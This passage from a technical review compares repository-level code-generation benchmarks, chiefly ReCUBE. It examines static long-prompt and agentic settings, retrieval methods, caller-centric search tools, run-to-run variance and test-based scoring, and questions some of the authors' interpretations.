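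ReCUBE and FrontierCS 2 differ in what counts as a pass. In ReCUBE, a model succeeds if it restores the original behaviour, while FrontierCS 2 requires it to improve on the original. On the SVG-EAR task, the agent's code must take at most 0.96 times as long as the original and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits of the original's, on every held-out case. An agent that restored the original code perfectly would be about 4% too slow and would fail.

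The agent can learn from the repository what its code must accept and return, but not how to outperform the original code, which takes a new idea or better engineering. In a task about looking up database entries without revealing which ones, the model Muse Wonder 1.0 used a technique found in disk storage to replace a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, making every reply smaller. A benchmark that compared the code with the original could not have given credit for this improvement.

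Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 58% of its runs, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed, including SVG-EAR. GPT-6 Astra came closest on SVG-EAR. Its code was faster than the original on every clip, and its videos were on average closer to those made with full attention, but it missed the image-quality limits on two clips. We can infer almost nothing from that failure about whether the model understood the repository. Even the passes are hard to interpret as evidence of understanding, because an agent must understand the surrounding code to succeed but also needs much more than that.

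### Reading a failure at each size

The larger the hole, the more explanations there are for a failed task:

| What is removed | What is left | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| One function | The rest of its file and all other files | The model missed a detail, often one in the same file, or made an ordinary coding error |
| One file's working code | All other files, with signatures and any docstrings in the target | The model did not find or use cross-file context, made a coding error in one of many functions, or faced a test that no remaining file could explain |
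| Several functions in research code | The other functions and the text of the paper | One function out of several was wrong, the missing functions were evidence for each other, or the agent ran out of steps |
| A whole feature | Unrelated features, shared helper code and a long description | The model planned badly, left files inconsistent with each other, guessed at an interface, or misread the description |
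| A whole repository | A description, sometimes with a skeleton | The parts did not build together, or a few tests failed in an otherwise working program |
| A paper's contribution | The code around it and practice scores | The model restored the original or came close to it, but did not improve on it by enough |

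## Giving the model the repository in one prompt

ReCUBE's main experiment uses a static setting, where the model answers from one long prompt and cannot open anything else, run its code or fix mistakes.

### What the prompt contains

The prompt starts with instructions that name the target file, list what the mask removed, and tell the model to write every import and function body. The repository context follows in three marked sections. One contains the README and related documents. Another describes the project's outside software. For each package in the dependency list, Hong and colleagues pasted in the full description from the Python Package Index, the public catalogue of Python packages. The last contains the source code, with each file under a heading that gives its path.

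Together, these sections average 71,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. For the invented project, the prompt would include the masked `settings.py` and the full text of `app.py` and `errors.py`. It would therefore include the line in `app.py` that unpacks two values, though in a real task that line might have tens of thousands of tokens on either side.

The model must reply with the complete file in a single code block and nothing else, so that a program can extract it for testing.

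### Results for eight models

Hong and colleagues published these results in March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken all eight. Besides the strict pass rate, the researchers report an average pass rate, which is the share of each task's tests that pass, averaged across tasks. The last column gives results for five of the models in a variant where the model writes some reasoning before the code.

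| Model | Strict pass rate | Average pass rate | Strict pass rate with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.57% | 60.43% | 37.29% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.43% | 54.02% | 33.98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.56% | 51.53% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.69% | 40.28% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.34% | 38.54% | 24.86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 25.07% | 36.83% | 26.59% |
| Devstral Small | 21.76% | 30.20% | 19.22% |
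| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.66% | 23.17% | – |

GPT-5 passed every test on about three in eight files. With 366 tasks, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and larger if tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. Its four-point lead over GPT-5 Mini could therefore be due to chance, though its lead over the bottom half of the table is secure. GPT-5 Mini cost under 3 cents a task, compared with 12 cents for GPT-5.

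Together, the two pass rates show how close the models came on the tasks they failed. On tasks where GPT-5 missed at least one test, it still passed about 37% of the tests on average. Claude 3 Haiku passed less than 6%, so most of its files either worked completely or hardly worked at all. This is probably because Python cannot load a file with a syntax error or a wrong import, so all of the file's tests fail. ReCUBE deletes every import, which makes it easy for a model to get one wrong. A model that wrote `from error import SettingsWarning` instead of `from errors import SettingsWarning` would score zero on the invented task even if its function was perfect. The lowest scores may therefore depend as much on whether a file loads as on what its functions do.

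Results also varied by subject. The best model in each area passed 44.19% of the tasks on services that connect programs to language models and 36.23% of those on agent frameworks, while voice and speech code was much harder. Hong and colleagues conclude that projects centred on language models are easier in general, which fits the worry that models can fill in familiar kinds of code without reading the repository closely. But the agent framework result is weak evidence that these projects are easier, since 36.23% is slightly below GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark.

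### Written reasoning and the length of the answer

In the variant with written reasoning, the model first makes short notes under four headings: the project's purpose, the packages the target needs, the code the target interacts with, and its role in the project. The effect was small, even though making these notes requires the model to look for relevant code before writing any. GPT-OSS gained about five or six tasks and GPT-5 Mini about two, while GPT-5 lost about one, Qwen3-Coder about two and Devstral about nine.

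Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already reasons internally, so the extra notes may be redundant. They think GPT-OSS gained because its design supports structured reasoning. They also think the notes took up valuable space in the context windows of Devstral and Qwen3-Coder.

The explanation about space is doubtful. Qwen3-Coder had a window of 262,144 tokens, more than twice the 111,000 of the longest task. Devstral's window was 131,072 tokens, which left more than 40,000 spare on an average task even after allowing for the longest permitted answer. GPT-OSS improved with a window the same size as Devstral's. Devstral may instead have made poor notes and then followed them.

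The instructions for this variant also include, as a worked example, a made-up version of `app/agent/react.py`, a file in OpenManus, one of the benchmark's own projects. The example names its class `ReactAgent`, but the real name is `ReActAgent`. This could affect only a few tasks, and the masked file still shows the correct name, but an example from an unrelated project would have been safer.

A limit on answer length further complicates the comparison. The three open models, Qwen3-Coder, Devstral and GPT-OSS, could write at most 8,192 tokens in the plain setting. The answer has to be the whole file, so this limit allows roughly 800 lines of Python at ten tokens a line. A model that reached the limit in the middle of a function would probably leave a file that did not load and therefore failed every test, even if its earlier functions were correct and it had used the repository well.

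With written reasoning, the limit was 16,384 tokens, so the two conditions differ in their token limits as well as in the written reasoning. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers. If this usual reasoning counted towards the limit, some of the model's gain could have come from the higher limit. Running both conditions with the same limit would separate the two effects.

### Retrieving pieces instead

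Many repositories are too big for one prompt. The 11 Python projects in the benchmark REPOCOD average 290,110 lines of code. At ten tokens a line, that is almost three million tokens, far more than fit in a one-million-token context window.

The usual alternative is retrieval. A program cuts the repository into functions or short passages, scores each one for similarity to the task, and puts the few highest-scoring ones in the prompt. One common scoring method, BM25, looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Another compares embeddings, which can match passages that express the same idea in different words.

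Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, introduced REPOCOD and compared retrieval with something much simpler: showing the model the rest of the file that the missing function belongs to. Each of the 980 tasks asks for one function, given its signature and a docstring of more than ten lines. The projects' own tests check the result. These were the pass rates of the four commercial models:

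| Model | Functions retrieved by BM25 | Functions retrieved by embeddings | The function's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 18.5% | 20.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.1% | 15.0% | 18.7% |

Three of the four did best with the function's own file, and GPT-4o did about equally well with all three kinds of context. Most of the smaller open models did better with retrieved functions. These models are all old now, but the comparison is still useful for thinking about how context affects performance.

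Code in other files may still matter. About half of REPOCOD's functions use code from other files. On those, GPT-4o Mini passed 9.6% with the function's own file and 8.0% with BM25, a difference of about eight tasks. GPT-4o did slightly better with BM25. Most of GPT-4o Mini's advantage from the function's own file came from functions that use no other code in the project, where it passed 30.5% with the file and 22.6% with BM25. The file can't have helped there by supplying code to call, so it probably helped by showing how the project handles inputs, names things and reports errors.

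Liang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the functions that the original code called, together with a little of the code just before the gap. Its pass rate was 22.8%, lower than with the function's own file or with either kind of retrieval, even though a real developer would not know in advance which functions the code would call.

Li, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *MRG-Bench*, found the same pattern in 383 tasks across Python, Java and Go. Here the model gets a function's signature and the developer's own comment about it. They gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-33B different kinds of context:

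| Context in addition to the comment and signature | Average pass rate over three languages |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Signatures of the functions that the original code called | 8.7% |
| Full code of those functions | 12.8% |
| Five passages retrieved by embeddings | 12.9% |
| Passages retrieved by RepoCoder | 18.1% |
| Up to 6,000 tokens of the function's own file | 22.2% |

Adding far more code made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 32.5% of the tasks when given up to 6,000 tokens of the function's own file, and about 33.1% when given up to 100,000 tokens of code from the folder that contains the file. Its pass rate rose in Java and fell slightly in Python and Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and newer ones may use long prompts better.

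### Knowing what to write

Li and colleagues then sorted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures into two groups by cause. In more than 68% of the failures, the model failed to work out what the function was supposed to do. In the rest, it failed to work out how to do it, for example which helper function to call.

That figure is approximate. Five language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, voted on the cause of each failure, and the researchers kept only the 86.3% of cases where at least four agreed. Several models can agree and still be wrong, especially about what another model failed to understand.

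The result is plausible, though, because the comments are so short. In Go, the task description averages only 38 tokens. The result also helps explain why a list of helper functions made so little difference, since a model can't use helpers well if it has misunderstood the task. REPOCOD's long docstrings should make such misunderstandings rarer. When Liang and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures on REPOCOD, the main problems were missing input checks and mistakes in the core logic.

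ReCUBE is more like MRG-Bench in this respect, because more than half of its functions have no docstring. But its mask also removes the code in the target's own file, which was the context that helped most in MRG-Bench. That is one reason not to compare the two benchmarks' scores directly.

### Context that looks relevant

Retrieval by similarity can miss code that a function needs, because that code may not resemble the function's description. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a file-handling library. The task is to write `iteratepath`, which lists the parts of a file path. The original relies on a helper, `normpath`, which puts a path into a standard form. A recent search method gave the model the five most similar pieces of code. `normpath` was not among them, because its similarity score was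 0.592 and the top five required 0.792.

*Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "context utility dilution". The prompt appears relevant but lacks the evidence that determines how to write the code, often because text that merely resembles the task takes up the space. One case in the paper is the function `get_user_config` in Cookiecutter, a tool for creating new projects. The function has to choose between several sources of settings in a fixed order. It relies on a helper, `get_config`, for much of this, but the task description never mentions the helper.

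With a limit of 4,000 tokens, ordinary retrieval selected a README and other documentation that shared words with the description, but left out the helper. Other methods lost different facts. A language model's summary, for example, omitted the rule that the function should return a copy of the default settings, not the original. With these incomplete contexts, the model wrote its own code for reading the settings file, returned the original defaults, or mixed up two cases that should have been separate. Returning the original is a subtle error because any later change to the user's settings would also change the defaults for the rest of the program.

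Pan and colleagues propose Rivet, a method that tries to follow connections in the code. It ranks the project's files by shared words, related meaning and import links, and keeps the top six. From those files it follows imports, references, callers and configuration settings to other code. It fills the prompt in order of priority, and when space runs short it tries reducing a piece of code to its signature or a summary before leaving it out.

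Pan and colleagues tested Rivet against eight other methods with four models, two benchmarks of single functions, and limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Rivet had the highest pass rate in all 16 combinations. It averaged 54.51% with 4,000 tokens, while the strongest competing method averaged 50.07% with 4,000 and 52.47% with 8,000. At these lengths, choosing better evidence raised the pass rate more than doubling the amount of text did.

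One of the eight alternatives gave the model the exact location of the missing function and the surrounding code. Its pass rate was between 9 and 18 points lower than Rivet's. It also did worse than ordinary retrieval in every combination, whereas Li and colleagues found that the function's own file beat retrieval, so the comparison evidently depends on the set-up. The difference may be due to the newer models, a possibly smaller amount of local code, or Pan and colleagues' use of a coding agent, which may have been able to look up more for itself. Because each context went to an agent, these results are also not a pure test of answering from one prompt.

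Rivet collects callers as one kind of evidence, and their importance depended on the benchmark. When Pan and colleagues stopped Rivet from following links to callers, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 10.14 points on RepoExec, the smaller of the two benchmarks, but only 0.38 on DevEval. They suggest that on DevEval the other links usually led to the same code. So a benchmark can contain many callers without requiring a model to use them.

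### What one prompt can isolate

In ReCUBE's static setting, all models receive the same text, and no retrieval step can omit part of it. If a model mistakenly returns only a dictionary from `load_settings`, it does so even though `app.py` is in its prompt. The score therefore measures how well a model uses the text in its prompt more directly than a test with retrieval can, although general coding skill, lucky guesses and memory also affect it.

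The model still has to find a few important lines among 71,000 tokens. Extra text can also make the model's output worse. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites a study of code translation in which correctness was highest with a small number of examples in the prompt and fell as the researchers added more, even though they all fitted. A failure on ReCUBE could mean that the model missed the caller or that it misunderstood it.

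To help tell these apart, a researcher could retry each failed task with a prompt containing only the masked file and the few files that determine the tested behaviour. If the model then succeeded, the volume of text was probably the problem. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be its reasoning, its coding or the test itself. The researcher would need to choose the files carefully, because GPT-4o did worse on REPOCOD when given a list of the functions that the original called than when given the file around the gap.

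The static setting leaves out finding the right files in a project. *ContextBench* (2026) finds that coding agents still struggle with this. The static setting also leaves out learning from errors, which probably helped Codex get more files to build in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A static model fails the whole task over a wrong import that an agent could discover and correct in one step.

Hong and colleagues also did some of the work of finding relevant code themselves. They prepared a separate context for each of their hand-picked subsets, which probably kept a good deal of unrelated code out of the prompt in a large project such as openai-agents. A developer who wants help with a project of three million tokens has no such selection ready, so a person or a program has to make one before the model can use any of the code.

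## Letting an agent search the repository

In ReCUBE's agentic setting, the model starts with only instructions and the README and has to find the relevant files itself. Hong and colleagues put each masked project in a container, an isolated environment where a program can run commands without affecting the rest of the computer. The container holds the emptied target file, the project's other files, and working copies of the outside software the project needs.

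### One shell and 75 steps

A program called mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, connects the model to the container. It gives the model one tool, the shell, which runs typed commands for tasks such as listing files, searching them and starting programs. At each step, the model writes a brief thought and a block of commands. The program runs the commands and adds their output to the conversation, which the model sees in full at the next step.

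According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), if a reply has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the program returns an error message and the run continues. The run ends when the agent prints an agreed phrase to submit its work or reaches a limit. Hong and colleagues allowed 75 steps per task and five minutes per command.

SWE-bench uses the same program for a leaderboard that compares models rather than the tools around them, so the program is a sensible starting point for ReCUBE. However, some models may not perform their best with a program this simple.

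### A run on the invented project

The command `ls` lists files, `cat` prints a file, and `grep` searches files for a piece of text. A careful agent might use them like this to handle the `load_settings` task.

| Step | Command | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls` and `cat settings.py` | The project has three files, and the target function has one parameter and no docstring |
| 2 | `grep -rn "load_settings" .` | `app.py` unpacks the result into `settings` and `warnings` |
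| 3 | `cat app.py` | Each warning has a `line_number` and a `text` |
| 4 | `grep -rn "line_number" .` | `errors.py` defines a class with that attribute |
| 5 | `cat errors.py` | A warning stands for a line with no equals sign |
| 6 | A command that writes the new `settings.py` | Nothing yet |
| 7 | A command that creates a short `settings.txt` with a bad third line and runs `python app.py` | The program prints the number and text of the bad line, so the files work together |
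| 8 | A command that prints the agreed phrase | The run ends |

A less careful agent could write the obvious dictionary version right after step 1 and then run `app.py` on a file with two settings. Python would raise an error because a string has no attribute `line_number`. The agent could then search for that name, find `errors.py` and fix its code. Both agents would pass the same tests, although only the more careful one read the caller before writing its code.

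Neither would discover that a repeated setting should raise an error. Only the removed code recorded that rule, so extra steps would not help.

### Three models with and without search

Hong and colleagues ran the agentic setting in full on three models. The scores below are for the standard set of 366 tasks.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Strict pass rate, one prompt | Strict pass rate, agent | Average pass rate, one prompt | Average pass rate, agent |
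|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.76% | 23.82% | 30.20% | 35.21% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 262,000 | 25.34% | 25.76% | 38.54% | 38.94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 33.43% | 31.22% | 54.02% | 50.56% |

Searching the repository made little difference to how many files the models got fully correct. With search, Devstral solved about eight more tasks, Qwen3-Coder about two more, and GPT-5 Mini about eight fewer.

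Hong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the context window. They argue that a model with a small window benefits from reading a few files at a time, and that the benefit shrinks as the window grows. The three models do fall in the predicted order, but that would happen one time in six by chance, and the models differ in other ways too. Those with larger windows were also better at the static task, so the gain from searching also falls as general skill rises. Devstral's developer had tuned it specifically for coding agents, and every standard task fits in all three windows.

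The differences may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a completely different solution.

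Hong and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, but an agent's results can still vary between runs. In one of the programs that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% across ten runs at temperature zero. Two runs will usually differ by less than that, but gaps of 0.4 to 2.2 points are too small to show whether searching helped or hurt any of ReCUBE's three models.

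### Longer contexts

ReCUBE-Large tests the window explanation better because some of its longer contexts do not fit in the smaller windows. The table gives average pass rates. The toolkit in the last row is a set of extra search tools that Hong and colleagues built.

| Setting | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 55.86% | 38.36% | 13.72% |
| One prompt with written reasoning | 55.28% | 34.04% | 14.20% |
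| Agent | 54.47% | 35.48% | 33.74% |
| Agent with toolkit | 57.72% | 42.60% | 36.84% |

With a single prompt, Devstral's score fell from 30.20% on the standard set to 13.72% on the other set. On 39% of the tasks in that set, the prompt was too long and produced an error. If those tasks scored zero, Devstral averaged about 22.5% on the rest, still well below its standard score, so long prompts seem to have hurt it even when they fit. The tasks can't be much harder for Devstral, because as an agent it scored nearly the same on both sets.

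An agent helps a great deal when the context does not fit in the window. There is less support for the idea that the benefit shrinks steadily as windows grow. If a tight window made searching worthwhile, the agent should have helped Qwen3-Coder more on the longer tasks than on the standard ones. With the agent, Qwen3-Coder scored about the same on the standard tasks and 2.9 points worse on the longer ones. GPT-5 Mini, which has a larger window, lost only 1.4 points.

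GPT-5 Mini's static score was slightly higher on ReCUBE-Large than on the standard set. Doubling the amount of text evidently did not hurt its performance, although the two sets contain different tasks.

### Tools that start from the callers

Hong and colleagues suspected that agents were missing the most useful files, the ones that call the target. They built the Caller-Centric Exploration toolkit to point agents to those files.

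The toolkit uses a graph of the project that links folders, files, classes and functions. Each link shows that one item contains, imports, calls or inherits behaviour from another. Hong and colleagues kept the target file's contents out of the graph so that it could not reveal the code they had removed.

The main tool prints four views of the target, which would look roughly like this for the invented project:

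| View | What it lists | Result for `settings.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | The files that use the target, what they use and how often | `app.py` calls `load_settings` once |
| Inheritance | The parents of the target's classes, and other classes with the same parents | Nothing, because the target has no classes |
| Module context | Other files in the same folder and the imports they share | `app.py` and `errors.py` |
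| Similar files | Files with similar names, structure or vocabulary | Probably nothing useful |

The agent can also query the graph with short Python scripts, for example to list every file that uses a certain class. Another tool checks for syntax errors and functions the agent has left unwritten. The instructions recommend starting with the four views and require the agent to run the check before submitting.

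In the invented project, the caller view leads to `app.py` but not to `errors.py`, which never calls the target. The agent would have to notice `errors.py` in the module view or search for `line_number` as before.

The list of callers may also contain mistakes. One sample output lists a database utility as calling the `initialize` and `close` methods of `DocumentIngestionPipeline` ten times each, and a test file as calling `initialize` 35 times. Many classes have methods with these names, and in Python it is often hard to tell from the text which class a call refers to, so some of these calls may belong to other classes.

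### Gains and costs

All three models did better with the toolkit than with the shell alone. GPT-5 Mini's strict pass rate rose from 31.22% to 38.78%, Qwen3-Coder's from 25.76% to 28.45%, and Devstral's from 23.82% to 25.76%. GPT-5 Mini's gain of 7.56 points, or about 28 tasks, is larger than any spread that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. Either of the other two gains could be luck on its own, but the improvement across all three models is some evidence that they are real.

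With the toolkit, GPT-5 Mini also scored about a point higher than GPT-5 did with a single prompt. That lead is too small to mean much, but a cheaper model matching a stronger one is notable.

GPT-5 Mini cost about 12 cents a task as an agent, with or without the toolkit, which was about the same as GPT-5 cost with a single prompt. With a single prompt, GPT-5 Mini had cost under 3 cents a task and passed 33.43% of the tasks. The agent took an average of 20.3 steps with the toolkit and 21.4 without it.

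Hong and colleagues compare the two kinds of agent by percentage points of strict pass rate per dollar. The toolkit raised this figure from 254.6 to 312.5 for GPT-5 Mini. They leave out the static setting, which scores more than 1,200 on the same measure because a single prompt costs much less than an agent run.

On ReCUBE-Large, the toolkit reduced the average number of steps from 25.7 to 19.8 and the cost from 14.1 cents to 11.7. Hong and colleagues report that its advantage in points per dollar is wider there than on the standard set. But their figures exactly match the standard set's strict pass rates divided by the larger set's costs. They show that the toolkit saved money on longer projects, but they don't measure whether it improved the code more. With the toolkit, GPT-5 Mini's average pass rate rose by only 3.3 points on ReCUBE-Large, compared with 7.8 on the standard set. Qwen3-Coder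 gained more on ReCUBE-Large, where its rate rose by 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 on the standard set.

### Whether callers explain the gain

To find out whether callers matter, Hong and colleagues measured caller coverage, the share of the files calling the target that an agent opened. They then compared it with the agent's score. Across all tasks there was almost no correlation. When they split the tasks into four groups by difficulty, the correlation was about 0.40 in one group of moderately hard tasks, for both GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-Coder. (Zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one.)

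They interpret this to mean that agents can solve easy tasks without seeing the callers but need them for harder ones. That is plausible, and it is encouraging that both models show the same pattern. But this is the strongest of eight results, four groups for each of two models, so it may look stronger than it is because it was picked out afterwards. The tasks themselves could also explain the result. When a file has only one caller, an agent can easily open that caller, and the file may also be simpler to rebuild.

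Coverage is a rough measure. In the run above, the search in step 2 printed the line of `app.py` that unpacks two values, so an agent could have used that line without opening the file. An agent could also open every caller and misread them all.

With the toolkit, caller coverage rose at every difficulty level for both models. Scores rose most on the tasks that the shell-only agent had failed completely, and barely changed or fell slightly on the easiest ones. Hong and colleagues argue that this supports their interpretation, because callers should matter most on hard tasks.

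Chance would produce much the same pattern of gains on hard tasks and losses on easy ones. The tasks were sorted by the shell-only agent's score, and on a second attempt a score of zero cannot fall and a perfect score cannot rise. The effect can be large. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would vary between runs on more than a third of the tasks. Sorting those tasks by one run and then repeating it with no new tools would show the same kind of gains and losses. Chance does not account for GPT-5 Mini's overall gain, but it makes the pattern by difficulty weak evidence about callers.

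The checking tool could also contribute to this pattern. A file with a syntax error scores zero on every test, so its task falls in the hardest group. An agent that has to check its file before submitting would improve its score on some of these tasks without looking at any callers. The toolkit also shows the agent similar files, lists neighbouring ones and gives it advice on how to search. Hong and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so the gain can only be attributed to the toolkit as a whole.

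### Testing one kind of map at a time

*How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that ReCUBE lacks, but on other tasks. The researchers kept the agent and model fixed (Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5) and gave it one map of the repository at a time. One map was a call graph, which shows what each function calls and what calls it. Others showed how definitions nest inside files, which files import which, or what the documentation says. The last combined all of these.

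| Task | No map | Call graph | Combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the faulty file from a bug report, in ten guesses | 71.7% | 77.0% | 82.9% |
| Fix a reported problem (SWE-bench Pro) | 49.0% | 46.2% | 50.6% |
| Repair a security flaw | 28.9% | 34.3% | 29.5% |
| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 44.7% | 37.9% | 47.8% |

The call graph helped on two tasks and hurt on two, but with 150 to 250 examples per task, any of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the combined map helps find faulty files is much stronger. The agent using it found every faulty file that the ordinary agent found, plus 17 more.

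Two Linux bugs show that a call graph can help or mislead an agent. In one, the system froze while copying files to a network drive, and the fault was in code two layers below the part that froze. The agent with the call graph followed it to the fault, while the agent without one failed to find it after 42 actions. In the other, a wireless card hung when the computer went to sleep. No direct call linked the faulty driver to the functions in the bug report, so the agent followed the call graph into unrelated power-management code. An ordinary text search ranked the right file first.

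The maps also reduced how much the agent had to read. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent with the call graph used 26% fewer tokens than the ordinary agent. But the hard part was often writing the fix. Of the 27 problems that the ordinary agent fixed and the agent with the call graph did not, there were 22 where the latter edited the right files but wrote the wrong fix.

These tasks require a bug-fixing agent to find where to make a change, whereas a ReCUBE agent knows the location from the start. In ReCUBE, callers are useful mainly because they show how the missing code should behave. The results from Sepidband and colleagues therefore can't show that callers are unimportant for masked files. They do show that the benefit of a call graph depends on the task, much as the value of Rivet's caller links depended on the benchmark in the tests by Pan and colleagues. They also show that combining several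 maps can have quite a different effect from using any one of them.

A researcher could settle much of this by giving ReCUBE's agent only the caller view, only the checking tool, or an equally long list of randomly chosen files. It would also help to measure more than whether agents open callers. *ContextBench* compares the code that agents inspect with code that people have verified as necessary for the fix. Before submitting, each agent must also list the code it considers essential, which helps to distinguish that code from code it merely opened. With GPT-5, more elaborate agent programs did not necessarily find better context than a basic one.

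### What else changes when a model becomes an agent

Searching is only one of the things that change between the static and agentic settings, so the difference between a model's two scores does not isolate its search ability.

An agent can run its code by starting the program that calls the target, then read any error and try again. Some ReCUBE projects include test files that use the target, and an agent can run those too, while a static model can only read them. This feedback probably helped Codex on PolyCodeEval's whole-file tasks.

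The agent also has different information, because the static prompt only describes each outside package, while the container holds the package itself. The agent can read the package's code or run a function to see what it returns. This is useful to a programmer, but it is not repository context. A container can also hold a copy of the masked file.

The limit on reply length also matters less for an agent, because it can write a long file in several pieces. Devstral and Qwen3-Coder had the same limit of 8,192 tokens per reply in both settings, so some of Devstral's small gain could come from being able to split up long files.

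The form of the answer can matter even more. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Nano on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 31 as an agent in mini-SWE-agent, in conversations that generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. It solved none when given single prompts of 64,000 tokens that included every file it needed to change. Qwen3-Coder 30B, tested only with the long prompts, solved 7%.

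Raju and colleagues conclude that these models cannot reason reliably over long contexts, but at least part of the collapse probably came from the difficulty of writing a valid patch. The static answers had to be patches, which are lists of edits with exact line numbers, and many had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. ReCUBE asks for a complete file instead, and the same Qwen3-Coder model did as well there from prompts averaging 71,000 tokens as it did by searching.

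Format errors can also severely hamper an agent. GPT-OSS 20B made about 25 of them per task in ReCUBE's agentic setting, equal to a third of the 75-step limit, and it never used the toolkit when it was provided. Hong and colleagues reported the model's agentic results separately and attributed the problem to a mismatch between mini-SWE-agent and Harmony, the message format that OpenAI used to train the model.

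*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) supports that diagnosis. Mavrin adapted mini-SWE-agent to use Harmony and added tools that the model kept calling even when they were unavailable. GPT-OSS 20B then solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, nearly matching OpenAI's published 60.7%. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, the larger GPT-OSS 120B had scored only 26%, and its logs contained 860 calls to a file-editing tool that did not exist. GPT-OSS 20B's low score as an agent in ReCUBE is therefore not evidence that it uses a repository badly.

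Models without such an obvious mismatch are also affected. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with SWE-agent, an older program with more tools. This 10.4-point gap is large compared with the differences on ReCUBE's standard set, where no model's strict pass rate differed by more than 2.2 points between the static setting and the shell-only agent.

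The limit on an agent's steps can change the result too. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, had a model rebuild masked methods (functions that belong to a class) from Django, a framework for building websites. The model passed 66.57% of the tasks without working as an agent. Working as an agent, it passed 39.62% with a limit of ten steps and 63.51% with a limit of 75. A benchmark with the lower limit would have made searching look much more harmful than one with the higher limit. ReCUBE's limit was probably high enough for GPT-5 Mini, which used about 21 steps on average.

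To isolate the effect of searching, a researcher could keep the agent, its tools and the step limit the same and change only the starting context. The agent would start half of the runs with the full context from the static prompt and the other half with only the README, so that it had to find the rest. It could run code and correct mistakes in both conditions, so a difference in score would mostly come from having to search. Repeating the experiment without letting the agent run code would show how much the error messages helped.

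## How the rebuilt code is tested and scored

Both the static and the agentic setting end with a rebuilt file. ReCUBE, like most newer benchmarks, checks that file by running tests, so its scores depend on how good the tests are.

### Why running code replaced comparing text

Text comparison can misjudge a whole file as easily as a single line. Suppose a model rebuilt `settings.py` from the invented project exactly, except that the last line returned only `settings`. The file would be missing ten of about 540 characters, so its edit similarity would be about 98%, but `app.py` would crash. A correct version with different variable names and a different loop would score much lower.

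The same mismatch appears in real results. In *RepoMasterEval*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed lines, blocks and functions from six Python and TypeScript projects and scored ten models by both tests and exact match. On the Python tasks, Codestral-22B and GPT-3.5 passed the tests at nearly the same rate (35.65% and 35.30%), but Codestral reproduced the original text in 14% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 6%. A ranking by exact match would have put Codestral far ahead for writing more like the original developers. Chen and colleagues also favor tests because human developers use them to judge code.

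Some researchers still score generated code by how closely its text matches the original. *Green AI* (2026) runs tests on small, self-contained problems but uses text similarity for RepoBench, because running that code would mean installing each project's dependencies and building it. *In Line with Context* (2026) gives another reason for comparing text, which is that test scores varied considerably from run to run. That variation is a better reason to repeat the runs than to drop the tests, because a consistent score isn't useful if it measures the wrong thing.

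### How ReCUBE gets its tests

Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1, working as an agent in Claude Code, write one test file for each target. The agent had access to the whole project, including the original target file. They instructed it to find every place that imports or calls the target, note the file and line, and turn those uses into tests.

In OpenManus, for example, the file `app/agent/browser.py` creates a user message by calling `Message.user_message` with text and an image. One test makes the same kind of call with the text "Check this" and a dummy image, then checks that the message has the right role, text and image. The instructions contrast tests like this with trivial ones, such as one that adds a message to a chat memory and checks only that the memory is no longer empty.

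The agent then ran the tests on the reference implementation in a container. When a test failed, the agent had to correct the test or add a missing file to the container, then run everything again. Code that needs a graphics processor had to be tested with stand-ins so the tests could run on an ordinary computer.

A test that passes on the original code is possible to pass, but it may not catch mistakes. The instructions therefore required the agent to consider what errors a model might make and whether the tests would catch them, but did not require it to run the tests on any wrong code.

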